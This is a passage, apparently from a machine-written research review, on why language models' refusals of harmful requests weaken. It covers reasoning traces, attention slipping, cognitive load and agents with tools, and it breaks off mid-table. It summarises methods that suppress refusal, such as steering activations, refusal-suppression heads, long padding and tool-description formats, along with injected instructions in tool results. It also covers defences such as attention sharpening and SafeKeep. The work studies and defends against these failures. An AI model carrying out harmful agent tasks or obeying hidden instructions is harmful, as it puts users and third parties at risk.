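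To find out where in the trace this happens, the researchers selected prompts whose outcome depended strongly on the trace and sampled 32 of them for each of two models. They cut each trace after successive sentences and had the model finish each shortened trace ten times. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the variation in compliance often dropped sharply after the first sentence. For one request, two openings with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00. This model was distilled, meaning it learned to reason by imitating traces from a larger model. A second model distilled from the same teacher responded similarly to the two openings, with scores of 1.00 and 0.13, so both may have inherited the association. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained with deliberative alignment, the variation narrowed more gradually.

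*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) finds early commitment in GPT-OSS-20B too. A linear probe trained on the activation at the first reasoning token predicted whether the final answer would be a refusal. Across four open models, it ranked a refused prompt above an answered one 84% to 95% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The identity of the first token predicted the outcome barely better than chance, so the probe was using other information in the activation.

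Ri and colleagues also cut traces short and sampled eight answers from each stump. If $q$ is the share of refusals among those answers, their disagreement is

$$V = 4q(1-q)$$

which is 1 when the answers split evenly and 0 when they all agree. After only 20% of the trace, the average was already below 0.2 in every model, about what one would get if 95% of answers agreed. Ri and colleagues conclude that the rest of the reasoning mostly completes a course that is already set.

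However, this measure could miss a late change in the model's decision. A model that always refused after 20% of its reasoning and always complied after all of it would score 0 at both points. The comparison of answers with and without reasoning is more convincing. The majority outcome was the same either way for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt.

Signs of deliberation seldom affected the answer either. In 15% to 34% of traces, the reasoning switched at least once between leaning toward refusal and leaning toward compliance. Ri and colleagues resampled answers from before and after each switch and found that 71% to 92% of the switches had no statistically significant effect on the answers.

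The two studies can be reconciled. A probe can do well across thousands of prompts if most of them are clear cases for the model, while Yamaguchi and colleagues found the turning point in prompts they chose because the outcome varied. The reasoning seems to change little for most requests, but for a minority, the opening of the trace pushes the model toward refusing or complying, and the later text usually continues in that direction.

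### What the written reasoning contributes

Even when a reasoning trace only continues an early tendency, it can make that tendency harder to reverse. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) studied this using 100 harmful requests that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B normally refuses. They pushed the model's activations away from refusal and varied how they treated the written reasoning.

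| Push away from refusal | Reasoning | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original | 39% |
| Yes | None | 70% |
| Yes | Written anew during the push | 94% |
| No | The trace written during the push | 48% |

The push succeeded less often with the original trace (39%) than without it (70%), so the trace protected the refusals. But a trace written during the push led to harmful answers in 48% of cases even after the push had ended. Written reasoning thus seems to preserve whichever tendency it expresses. These results come from one small model, and Yang and colleagues did not test which sentences in the traces were responsible.

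*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) supports the same conclusion. In the models it examines, reasoning rarely becomes harmful, but when it does, the final answer tends to become more harmful too instead of returning to safety. A long trace gives a model more chances to correct itself, but current models seldom use them.

### The refusal cliff

Dilution implies that the refusal signal fades over the course of the reasoning. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, found a different pattern. This team, which is not the one that studied suppressed and surviving heads in Llama, trained a linear probe on 256 examples to predict refusal from a last-layer activation. For an activation $h_j$ at token $j$, the refusal score is

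$$P(\text{refusal} \mid h_j) = \sigma(W^{\top} h_j + b)$$

where $W$ and $b$ are learned and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. They then read the score at every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning.

In several models with weak safety training, the score for harmful requests rose, levelled off and stayed high through the reasoning. It then dropped abruptly at the last few tokens before the answer, which are fixed markers that close the reasoning. The researchers call this drop the refusal cliff. Before the drop, the scores were comparable to those of related models with better safety training. Those models had little or no cliff, and in some of them the score rose at the end.

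The drop may come from the closing markers themselves, since the choice of markers affects the activations whatever the request is. This is less likely given that the better-trained models also close their reasoning with fixed markers. The probe also learned from refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones, so, like the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues, it can't separate harm from refusal. The high plateau may mean only that the model still represents the subject as harmful, even if it was never going to refuse.

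Experiments on attention heads give firmer support for a late loss of refusal. Yin and colleagues applied the probe to each head's output at the cliff separately, to see whether the head pushed toward refusal or away from it. A small number, mostly in the deeper layers, pushed strongly away, and the researchers called these refusal suppression heads. When they switched off the top 3%, the rate of harmful answers fell below 10%, so the models could evidently still refuse. They don't recommend this as a fix, because the same heads may serve other purposes and removing many of them can make the output collapse. Instead, they used the size of the cliff to choose examples for safety training.

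Ri and colleagues measured how far apart a model's activations were for requests it would eventually refuse and requests it would eventually answer. The gap was wide at the first token of the reasoning, narrow through the middle and wide again at the end, including in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, one of the models that Yin and colleagues studied. This can be consistent with the plateau, which is an average over harmful requests and doesn't separate refused requests from answered ones. Both results would follow if most harmful requests had similar activations in the middle of the reasoning, whatever their outcome, and diverged only near the end.

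### An experiment to separate dilution from the cliff

Existing measurements can't show whether the refusal signal fades gradually during reasoning or drops suddenly at the end. Zhao and colleagues measured the signal at the last token, where it would be low in either case. A sudden drop could also explain why the signal was weaker after longer reasoning. When Yin and colleagues cut the reasoning short and made the model answer immediately, the drop shrank and refusals increased, so longer reasoning may lead to a larger drop at the end.

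The two teams also studied different situations. Zhao and colleagues examined models that reasoned at length about something unrelated, while Yin and colleagues gave models harmful requests without a long unrelated task. Yin and colleagues found little or no cliff in Qwen3's thinking models, the same family in which Zhao and colleagues found that the signal fell as reasoning grew longer. Unrelated reasoning may dilute refusal in some models, while others lose it at the end of their reasoning even when they have reasoned about the request itself.

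To decide between the dilution and cliff accounts, researchers could test one model on the same set of harmful requests with several lengths of unrelated reasoning. They would measure the refusal signal at every token, including the closing markers, and count the refusals. Under dilution, the signal should fall gradually during the reasoning and already be low before the markers, whereas under the cliff account it should stay level until the markers and fall only there.

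Interventions would make the test stronger. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, puts the original request back into the context late in a task with tools. This should not systematically improve safety unless dilution is part of the problem. The same step could be used at the end of a long chain of thought. Repeating the request should restore refusals if dilution is the cause, whereas removing the suppression heads should restore them if the cause is a cliff.

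Neither intervention is conclusive by itself. Repeating the request might raise the signal so much that it remains even after the drop, and removing heads might make the model refuse all requests more often. The experiment therefore also needs a condition that adds harmless text of the same length, and every condition needs matched harmless requests to measure the harm gap.

### Turning reasoning on and off

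Some models can answer with or without reasoning, so the two modes can be compared within the same model. *When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for four Qwen3 models. Another language model rated their responses to harmful requests on a 5-point scale, and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful.

| Model | Harmful responses, reasoning off | Harmful responses, reasoning on |
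|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 15.4% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.8% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4% | 14.1% |

Reasoning made all four models less safe on this measure, and the largest model of the standard design changed most. Yan and colleagues report that the models often focused on answering thoroughly and overlooked the safety problem. In Qwen3-4B, harmful and harmless requests were easy to tell apart in the activations whether reasoning was on or off, but refusal and compliance overlapped during the reasoning. This fits a model that still detects harm but doesn't refuse in response.

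The table covers only harmful requests, so it can't show whether the models judged harm less well or became more willing to answer everything. Ri and colleagues tested both harmful and harmless requests and found mainly a change in willingness. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to refuse fewer of both, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both. No model refused more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones. Both refusal rates moved in the same direction, which need not widen the harm gap used for encoded requests.

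The content of the reasoning may matter more than its length. Yan and colleagues trained eight models on two versions of solutions to maths problems, similar in length. One version contained shortcuts, such as looking for confirmation of a first guess without checking it, and the other avoided them. All eight models gave more harmful responses after training on the shortcuts, while five gave fewer after training on the more careful version. The experiment concerns what models learn from reasoning rather than how long they reason about a given request, but it counts against the idea that length alone weakens refusal.

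Ri and colleagues tested length more directly by preventing models from ending their reasoning when they normally would. The extra reasoning hardly changed either refusal rate. This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of dilution, in which every additional token should make refusal less likely. But a model that keeps reasoning about the request may restate what the request means, so the result doesn't rule out dilution by unrelated text.

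### Evidence that more reasoning helps

The strongest claim that reasoning strengthens refusal comes from OpenAI. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how much computation two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, used for reasoning. In one test, they combined 60 harmful requests with 35 known attacks. For each request, they averaged the scores of the worst 10% of responses, so a model could not do well just by resisting the weak attacks. Robustness increased almost steadily with the amount of reasoning.

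In another test, 40 people tried to make o1-preview break its rules without knowing which of five reasoning levels it was using. The testers found 20 successful prompts at each level and then tried them at the other levels.

| Reasoning level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

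Testers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest. The benefit was uneven, since they needed about the same number at levels 2 to 4, and prompts from other levels worked about equally often at levels 3 to 5.

Extra reasoning did not help in every test. When an automated attacker could rephrase harmful requests freely, it soon succeeded at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity. Once an attacker has removed signs of bad intent from a question, answering it may no longer break the model's rules, and more reasoning won't change that. Reasoning worked best when the rule was explicit and it was clear whether a response broke it.

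Tests on open models suggest a similar division. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. Longer reasoning made models better at ignoring stray instructions inside a document. QwQ-32B, for example, ignored about 35% of them with the smallest budget and about 75% with the largest. The prompt had told the models to disregard such instructions, so they had an explicit rule to apply. Refusal rates for harmful requests stayed roughly the same as reasoning got longer. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them across the whole range of budgets.

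That flat line is for the final answers only. When Wu and colleagues judged the reasoning text, the safety rate for harmful requests fell by 20 to 40 percentage points as the budget grew. A longer trace gives harmful content more chances to appear, as repeated attempts at a request do. So a model can refuse just as often in its answers while its longer traces contain more harmful material, which matters if a user can read them.

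Reasoning helps most clearly when a model has to work out that a request is harmful. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested models on harmful aims that the models could only infer from a longer text. They counted a response as safe unless a judge gave it the highest score for fulfilling the harmful aim.

| Model and length of text | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
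|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, 16,000 tokens | 7% | 60% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, no added text | 72% | 91% | 92% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, 64,000 tokens | 12% | 40% | 63% |

At low effort, adding 64,000 tokens of text cut GPT-OSS-120B's safe responses from 72% to 12%, as dilution would predict. Higher effort raised the figure back to 63%, even though it added still more tokens to the context. Additional text can therefore weaken refusal when it obscures the harmful aim and strengthen it when it makes the aim explicit. The reasoning traces of GPT-OSS-20B support this explanation. The model failed to recognise the harm in 72.7% of responses at low effort, 21.7% at medium and 13.0% at high. Fu and colleagues caution that better recognition may not be the only reason for the improvement.

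Of these tests, this one is the most similar to an encoded request, because in both cases the model has to work out what the text means before it can judge it. It suggests that a model that reasons about what it has decoded should refuse more reliably than one that answers immediately. But the benefit probably depends on earlier safety training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) finds that extra reasoning adds the most robustness to models that are already robust, and both GPT-OSS models were explicitly trained to apply safety rules.

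Additional reasoning improves safety less as the reasoning gets longer. In GPT-OSS-20B, raising reasoning effort from low to medium increased the share of safe responses by 53 percentage points. Raising it from medium to high added only 16 more, while roughly doubling the length of the reasoning.

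## Is the cause a loss of attention, as in a distracted person?

A model that fails to refuse while decoding text or solving a puzzle could be distracted in two senses. Its attention weights could move away from the harmful request, or the secondary task could use up some limited capacity that the model also needs to judge the request. Researchers have measured attention moving away from harmful requests, but their measurements don't prove that this is why refusals disappear. The evidence for the capacity explanation is much weaker.

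### What distraction does to people

Psychologists call the failure to notice a visible but unexpected object inattentional blindness. *Gorillas in our midst* (Simons and Chabris, 1999), its best-known demonstration, analysed the answers of 192 people who had counted one team's passes in a 75-second video of two teams passing basketballs. Partway through, a woman with an umbrella or a person in a gorilla suit walked among the players for five seconds, and 46% of the viewers did not notice.

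People missed more when their task was harder. Of the viewers who kept a single count of all passes, 64% noticed the intruder, compared with 45% of those who kept separate counts of bounced and aerial passes. Both groups watched the same videos, so the difference came from the task. But it was clear only in the videos that showed the players as partly transparent (56% against 27%). With ordinary footage, the rates were 71% and 62%, a difference that could be chance. What people were looking for also mattered. The gorilla was black, and 58% of those following the black team saw it, compared with 27% of those following the white team.

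People who say they noticed nothing unusual may still have detected something. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025), people judged the lengths of two lines while an unexpected third line flashed on the screen, and 28.6% said they had noticed nothing unusual. When asked which side the line had been on, 63.6% of these people chose correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Similarly, a model's failure to refuse doesn't prove that it failed to detect harm.

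Dual-task interference is the more general drop in performance when people do two things at once. When two signals come in quick succession and each needs its own response, people typically respond more slowly to the second. *Dual-task interference in simple tasks* (1994), a review, attributes this to a "stubborn bottleneck" in choosing actions and probably in retrieving memories, where one task has to wait for the other. *Advancing an account of hierarchical dual-task control* contrasts this with capacity sharing, in which both tasks proceed at the same time and share a limited capacity. Both accounts assume that something is limited, so anyone who says a model is overloaded needs to identify what is limited in the model.

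### What can run short in a transformer?

A harder task doesn't use up a transformer's attention as it might a person's. Each attention head's weights add up to one whatever the text, and all 1,152 heads in Qwen3-8B compute their weights at every token. The same layers run each time, so the model can't tire or save effort by skipping the components that produce refusals.

A model can also draw on the request's tokens each time it writes a new token, whereas a viewer who missed the gorilla can't rewind the video.

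Transformers do have limits. Tokens compete for each attention head's weight. The number of layers caps how many steps a model can complete before it writes the next token, which may be why it recognises some encoded text too late. Activations have a fixed length, so signals from two tasks might interfere. And because the model writes one token at a time, it can't begin a refusal and the solution to a puzzle at once. This last limit most resembles the human bottleneck in choosing actions.

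The gorilla comparison also suits some secondary tasks better than others. It fits a harmful instruction in a stray document that a model reads while working on travel receipts, because the instruction is unrelated to the task, as the gorilla was to the counting. But an encoded request is what the model is working on, so a model that decodes it without registering the harm is more like a typist who copies a letter accurately but couldn't say what it was about.

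### A machine version of the gorilla experiment

Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, wrote 64 radiology scenarios that each described a lung nodule and an unrelated, life-threatening finding. Four models mentioned the dangerous finding almost every time when told to report everything clinically significant. When they were told to give a detailed work-up of the nodule instead, GPT-4o mentioned the dangerous finding in 8% of scenarios, GPT-4o-mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%.

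A follow-up with 24 of the scenarios suggests that distraction is not the cause, although the omissions resemble it. Shin asked the models between zero and three questions about the nodule. If they were overloaded, each extra question should have made them omit more. Instead, a single question cut mentions of the dangerous finding from 100% to nearly zero, and with three questions Haiku's rate rose back to 88%, while the OpenAI models stayed at zero. Answers were also shortest with one question, averaging 189 characters compared with 1,046 with three. Shin concludes that the omissions depend on how much the model takes its answer to cover, and notes that transformers lack the human attention bottleneck.

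Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned the finding in 96% of scenarios even when the instructions forbade it, so a narrow task doesn't necessarily suppress a warning. The experiment didn't measure refusal, and a model that keeps to the question is arguably following instructions. Still, the results raise the possibility that a model with ample capacity to consider safety might fail to refuse during a task because it treats safety as outside the job, rather than because it is distracted.

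### Measuring attention to the request

*Attention Slipping* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that attention shifts. The researchers studied 100 harmful requests accompanied by text meant to prevent refusal. The prompts did not require a secondary task, so the results bear on attention and refusal in general rather than on decoding or puzzles.

For head $h$ in layer $l$, they added up the weights on the request's tokens at the moment when the model was about to write the first token of its answer:

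$$p^{h,l} = \sum_{s \in R} a^{h,l}_{n,s}$$

Here $R$ is the set of tokens in the request and $n$ is the last token of the prompt. The attention rate compares this total with and without the added text:

$$\text{ar}^{h,l} = \frac{p^{h,l}_{\text{with added text}}}{p^{h,l}_{\text{request alone}}}$$

An attention head that gives the request 40% of its weight when the request stands alone and 12% when the text is added has an attention rate of 0.3. In Gemma2-9B, the median rate across all layers and heads was about 0.8 at the start of the attack and about 0.3 at the end. The added text was equally long at both points, so extra tokens crowding out the request can't explain the drop. The rate also dropped in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. With other kinds of added text, the rate fell as harmful answers became more common.

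The attention rate is a crude measure, however. A head that drops from 90% to 27% counts the same as one that drops from 1% to 0.3%, even though the second head never attended much to the request. The median also treats all heads as equally important, but Yin and colleagues could prevent most refusals in Llama-3-8B by changing the outputs of just eight heads. Arditi and colleagues looked specifically at heads that contribute to refusal, so their smaller study is more informative on this point.

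A simultaneous fall in attention and refusal also doesn't prove that one causes the other. The added text could suppress refusal by some other route and shift attention as a side effect. All 100 requests were harmful, so the results don't show whether the attention rate would fall just as far for a harmless request with the same text around it. The same uncertainty about cause applies to the falling attention to the request that Zhao and colleagues saw during long reasoning. To find out whether attention is the cause, researchers have to change it and see what happens to refusals.

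### Does sharper attention bring refusals back?

Hu and colleagues tried this with a remedy they call attention sharpening. It divides every attention score by a temperature $T$ below 1 before the softmax:

$$a'_{t,s} = A_t \cdot \frac{\exp\left(q_t \cdot k_s / (T\sqrt{d})\right)}{\sum_{j \le n} \exp\left(q_t \cdot k_j / (T\sqrt{d})\right)}$$

The sum covers the $n$ tokens of the prompt, and $A_t$ is the total weight that the head would normally give them. The prompt therefore keeps its usual share of the weight, and only the division among its tokens changes. At $T = 1$ nothing changes. Lower temperatures exaggerate existing differences. If two tokens have 60% and 40% of the weight, setting $T$ to 0.2 changes their shares to about 88% and 12%.

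The researchers chose a temperature for each model and tested it on prompts that had already produced harmful answers. To check whether that temperature made ordinary answers worse, they also gave each model 805 everyday instructions and measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to one from an older OpenAI model.

| Model | Harmful answers: normal | Harmful answers: sharpened | Ordinary answers preferred: normal | Ordinary answers preferred: sharpened |
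|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 75% | 79.5% | 78.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 53% | 79.1% | 76.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 47% | 86.8% | 84.4% |
| Gemma2-9B | 100% | 28% | 87.1% | 84.4% |
| Average | 100% | 51% | 83.2% | 80.7% |

On average, sharpening halved the rate of harmful answers and lowered performance on ordinary ones by 2.4 points. But the rate without sharpening was 100% only because the researchers had selected prompts that worked. The models also chose their words partly at random, so some of these prompts might have failed on a second try even without sharpening. A test with attacks made against the sharpened models avoids this problem. The average success rate was 42% with normal attention, 34% at a temperature of 0.4 and 23% at 0.2. Most of the benefit seems to have gone to the weaker models. Qwen's rate fell from 63% to 11%, while Llama's fell only from 11% to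 9%.

Changing attention reduces harmful answers, but it isn't clear why. Hu and colleagues acknowledge two possibilities. Sharper attention may focus on the request, so that the model recognizes the harm and refuses, or on the surrounding text, so that the model misses the request and writes about something else. Their classifier counted harmful answers rather than refusals, so their results don't distinguish refusals from off-topic answers. The same ambiguity made some models seem safe when they had merely failed to understand a translated request.

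Two defences that alter the prompt but not the attention formula make the result even harder to interpret. One weakens the influence of selected tokens and reduced harmful answers to 48% on the same prompts, slightly better than sharpening. The other, SmoothLLM, randomly changes several copies of the prompt and combines the responses. It reduced harmful answers to 29%, although the share of preferred ordinary answers fell to 66.1%. Both defences also raised the attention rate, which Hu and colleagues take as support for their account. But carefully tuned prompts may be fragile, in which case almost any disturbance would stop some of them from working.

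A more specific test would increase the attention weight on the request's tokens alone and, in a comparison condition, give the same increase to other tokens. If lost attention is the cause, refusals should return only when the request gets the extra weight. The test would also need harmless requests surrounded by the same text.

### Adding arithmetic to a reading test

None of this addresses whether a secondary task uses up capacity. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (Emura and Sugawara, 2026) comes closer, with an experiment modelled on tests of human working memory. Seven models answered yes-or-no questions about plausible sentences, such as "The bartender blended the cocktail", and implausible ones, such as "The cocktail blended the bartender". People under pressure tend to misread the implausible sentences as the plausible ones,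 because they rely on what usually happens instead of on the grammar.

The models saw the sentences in three conditions. In one, the sentences stood alone. In another, arithmetic problems were mixed in with the words and the instruction was to ignore them. In the third, the same problems were there and the models had to solve them. For each condition $t$, the researchers calculated how much better a model did on plausible sentences, and then compared the two conditions that contained arithmetic:

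$$\Delta_t = \text{accuracy}_{\text{plausible},t} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{implausible},t}$$

$$D = \Delta_{\text{solve}} - \Delta_{\text{ignore}}$$

$D$ would be about zero if the longer, jumbled text caused all the errors. It was above zero in most types of sentence for GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini, so solving the arithmetic problems changed how these models read, beyond any effect of longer input. The effect was small in o3-mini and o4-mini, which still answered nearly every question correctly. In GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3 and Gemma-3, accuracy on implausible sentences fell about as much when the models could ignore the arithmetic as when they had to solve it, so the cluttered text is enough to explain these four models' errors.

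Even in the other three, limited capacity is only one possible explanation. When the models had to solve the problems, they wrote out the answers before turning to the question, so more text separated the sentence from the response. The instructions also told them to put accurate arithmetic ahead of the reading question, so a model could do worse at reading because it followed instructions. Errors were most common with 30-digit numbers, which fits overload, but 30-digit sums also take more text to write out.

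The experiment did not measure refusal, and it is unclear how its results would apply to refusal. The three models erred most often on sentences whose main words, read in order, suggested a plausible event that the grammar ruled out. If safety judgments failed in the same way, a model doing a second task might still react to an alarming word but miss a threat that depends on sentence structure. Habib and colleagues suspected that models do this with Bangla insults even without a second task. Nobody seems to have tested whether adding arithmetic makes it worse.

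### What would show real overload?

If overload weakens refusal, a harder secondary task should weaken it more when nothing else changes. The basketball study is a good template because the videos stayed the same and only the counting rule differed. Researchers could give a language model the same text with either an easy or a hard question about it, keeping the instructions and answers equal in length. Reasoning models tend to write more when a problem is harder, so the test would have to compare reasoning of similar length or switch reasoning off.

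The model's understanding of the request also has to stay the same. A harder cipher is therefore a poor way to increase the load, since the model may refuse less often simply because it understands less of the request. It would be better to leave the request in plain words, make an unrelated task harder, and measure recovery at each level of difficulty. The researchers should also check that the model does the unrelated task, because a model that gives up on it is under no load.

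Matched harmless requests are just as necessary because they show whether a harder task makes the model worse at judging harm or only more willing to answer everything. An easy task is also a useful control. If naming the first word of a passage lowers refusal as much as a difficult calculation does, the presence of another task matters more than its difficulty.

Published work on cognitive load meets parts of this standard, but none of the experiments described here both varies difficulty in a controlled way and measures refusal. *United Minds or Isolated Agents?* (2025) reports a pilot study that varied arithmetic difficulty while controlling input length. Attention spread over more tokens as the problems got harder, which the paper treats as a sign of higher load. But a harder problem may require information from more places, so wider attention doesn't necessarily mean that the model has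 run out of any resource.

*CogniLoad* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to separating the relevant factors, using logic puzzles with independent settings for complexity, number of statements and share of irrelevant statements. Across 22 reasoning models, the number of statements mattered most. One 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 89% with 20 statements to 66% with 50. Researchers who let length grow with difficulty are therefore likely to mistake the effect of one for that of the other. Even these puzzles don't separate the two completely, because the more complex ones can have more conditions in each statement.

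In *Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models*, Adapala (2025) varied the irrelevant text in prompts rather than the difficulty of the questions. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 85% of questions correctly without added text, 82% with neutral filler and 72% when 80% of the prompt was irrelevant material. This is some evidence that the kind of text matters as well as the amount. However, three of the five models got every question wrong even without added text, and a fourth often left out its final answer, so the finding comes from only one model.

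Adapala cites research on attacks as evidence that overload can weaken safety, as do Emura and Sugawara. A high attack success rate can't establish this by itself. A prompt that gives a model more to do is usually also longer, laid out differently and harder to understand, and each of these can reduce refusals even when the model has enough capacity.

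## Do refusals hold during long tasks with tools?

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. A program gives the model a request and descriptions of the tools it may use, such as tools for searching the web or sending email. The model writes a tool call, which names a tool and the values to pass to it. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the text, then the model reads everything so far and writes its next call. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit on steps.

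All this text is the agent's context. When an assistant processes a month of travel receipts, the context begins with the request, instructions and tool descriptions. It then fills with receipts, exchange rates, error messages and the assistant's own earlier steps, until the request is a tiny part of it. Refusal could weaken because the context is long, because of what it contains, or because the model has already begun to act.

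### Refusing a task and completing it

Many tests of harmful agent behaviour build on the tasks in *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024). *AgentHarm* contains 110 harmful tasks in 11 categories, such as fraud and harassment, and expands them to 440 by varying how much detail and help each request gives. Each task needs two to eight tools, which are imitations that return invented results, so the agent's actions have no effect outside the test.

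AgentHarm has two main scores. The refusal rate is the share of tasks in which another language model, acting as a judge, finds a refusal in the agent's messages. The judge reads all the messages because an agent sometimes refuses only after using several tools. The harm score measures how much of the task the agent completes, mostly through fixed checks such as whether the agent called the right tools in the right order.

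In 2024 tests that made no attempt to get around refusals, Mistral Large 2 refused 1.1% of the harmful tasks and had a harm score of 82.2%. GPT-4o refused 48.9% and scored 48.4%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85.2% and scored 13.5%. The refusal rate and harm score need not add up to 100%, because an agent can attempt a task without doing all the harm requested. GPT-4o, for example, sometimes used the tool but wrote a respectful message instead of the abusive one requested. Agents can also fail through lack of skill, as when GPT-3.5 Turbo invented the values it passed to tools, which it often did. Each harmful task therefore has a harmless counterpart on the same topic, which shows how well the agent performs when it has no reason to refuse.

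### Tool descriptions weaken refusal before the first step

A model can lose most of its tendency to refuse before it uses any tools. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B the same harmful requests as a chatbot and as an agent. It refused 58% of them as a chatbot and 3% as an agent.

To find out which part of the agent's context was responsible, they computed a refusal direction from chatbot prompts and measured how far the model's activations on other prompts pointed along it. They used 120 harmful requests and 120 minimally edited harmless versions. The table gives the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

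| Context | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Chatbot plus role description | 0.933 | 0.894 | 0.916 |
| The same plus instructions for using tools | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| The same plus tool descriptions (full agent) | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Full agent, tool descriptions in plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| Full agent, tool descriptions in nonsense words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |
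| Chatbot plus filler, as long as full agent | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.904 |

The full agent context lowers the figure by 0.136 on average. The tool descriptions account for most of this drop, about 0.10. Pan and colleagues attribute all of it to them, but the instructions and role description had already lowered the figure by 0.037. Filler of the same length has much less effect.

The format of the tool descriptions matters more than their content. Agents usually receive them in a structured format with nested fields and data-type labels. When Pan and colleagues rewrote the same information as plain text, the separation returned to about the level it had with no tool descriptions. When they kept the structure but replaced the meaningful words with nonsense, the separation stayed low. They suggest that training for tool use repeatedly pairs this format with taking action, so the format becomes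 a cue to act.

A new refusal direction, computed from Llama's agent prompts, separated harmful from harmless requests with a score of 0.834, compared with 0.740 for the original direction. Some of the difference between the two kinds of request had evidently moved to another direction, so lost information doesn't explain all of the drop in separation.

To test whether the structured format causes the missing refusals, the researchers computed the average change in Llama's activations when that format replaced plain text. They then subtracted this change while the model answered harmful requests, and refusals rose from 5.0% to 47.5%. When they subtracted twice as much, 77.5% of the responses were unusable. The increase in refusals suggests that the format plays a causal role, but the researchers did not compare it with the effect of shifting the activations in a random direction. They also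 did not test harmless requests, so the model may have become more likely to refuse anything.

The remedy, SafeKeep, first has the same model judge whether each request is safe, with the tool descriptions in plain text. If the model judges it safe, the unmodified agent carries it out. Otherwise the program blocks the tools and prefills the start of a refusal. Pan and colleagues also tested a version of the check that kept the structured format. The table shows results on AgentHarm in percent. The figures for harmless requests are calculated from the refusal rates and the overall accuracy, which gives harmful and harmless requests equal weight.

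| Model | Harmful refused: no check | Structured check | Plain-text check | Harmless handled correctly: no check | Structured check | Plain-text check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.0 | 6.2 | 72.2 | 99 | 100 | 86 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.3 | 36.9 | 73.3 | 98 | 97 | 94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.3 | 70.5 | 79.5 | 100 | 86 | 87 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 38.6 | 66.4 | 57.4 | 94 | 57 | 87 |
| Average | 23.8 | 45.0 | 70.6 | 98 | 85 | 89 |

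SafeKeep nearly triples the refusal of harmful requests but lowers correct handling of harmless ones by about 9 points. If every mishandled harmless request was a refusal, the harm gap rises from 0.22 to 0.59. Almost all of Llama's improvement comes from doing the check in plain text, while Gemini's comes mostly from having a check in any format. GPT-5.4-mini refuses more harmful requests with the structured check, but it also mishandles 43% of harmless ones, so its judgment is better with plain text too.

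SafeKeep also reduced the average success rate of malicious instructions hidden in tool results from 25.6% to 2.5%. GPT-5.4-mini did not contribute to this improvement, because it followed none of these instructions even without the check.

### Adding up to 200,000 tokens

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested much longer contexts by adding padding to 44 AgentHarm tasks. They chose the easiest version of each task, which spells out the steps and names the first tool, so that any failure would be more likely to come from the added text. The padding was random tokens, fiction, reference text on a related topic, or descriptions of other tasks that the agent should ignore. They put it either before the task, like a record of earlier work, or after it.

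The table summarises the results for random tokens after the task.

| Model | Advertised context limit | Refusal of harmful tasks | Performance on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million | Rose from about 5% to about 40% at 200,000 tokens | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | Fell from about 80%; accounts of the size differ | Fell to zero at 200,000 tokens |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Fell slightly up to 50,000 tokens, then jumped near the limit | Fell by 10 points |
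| GPT-5 | 400,000 | Stayed very high up to 150,000 tokens, the longest padding it could handle | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest tested |

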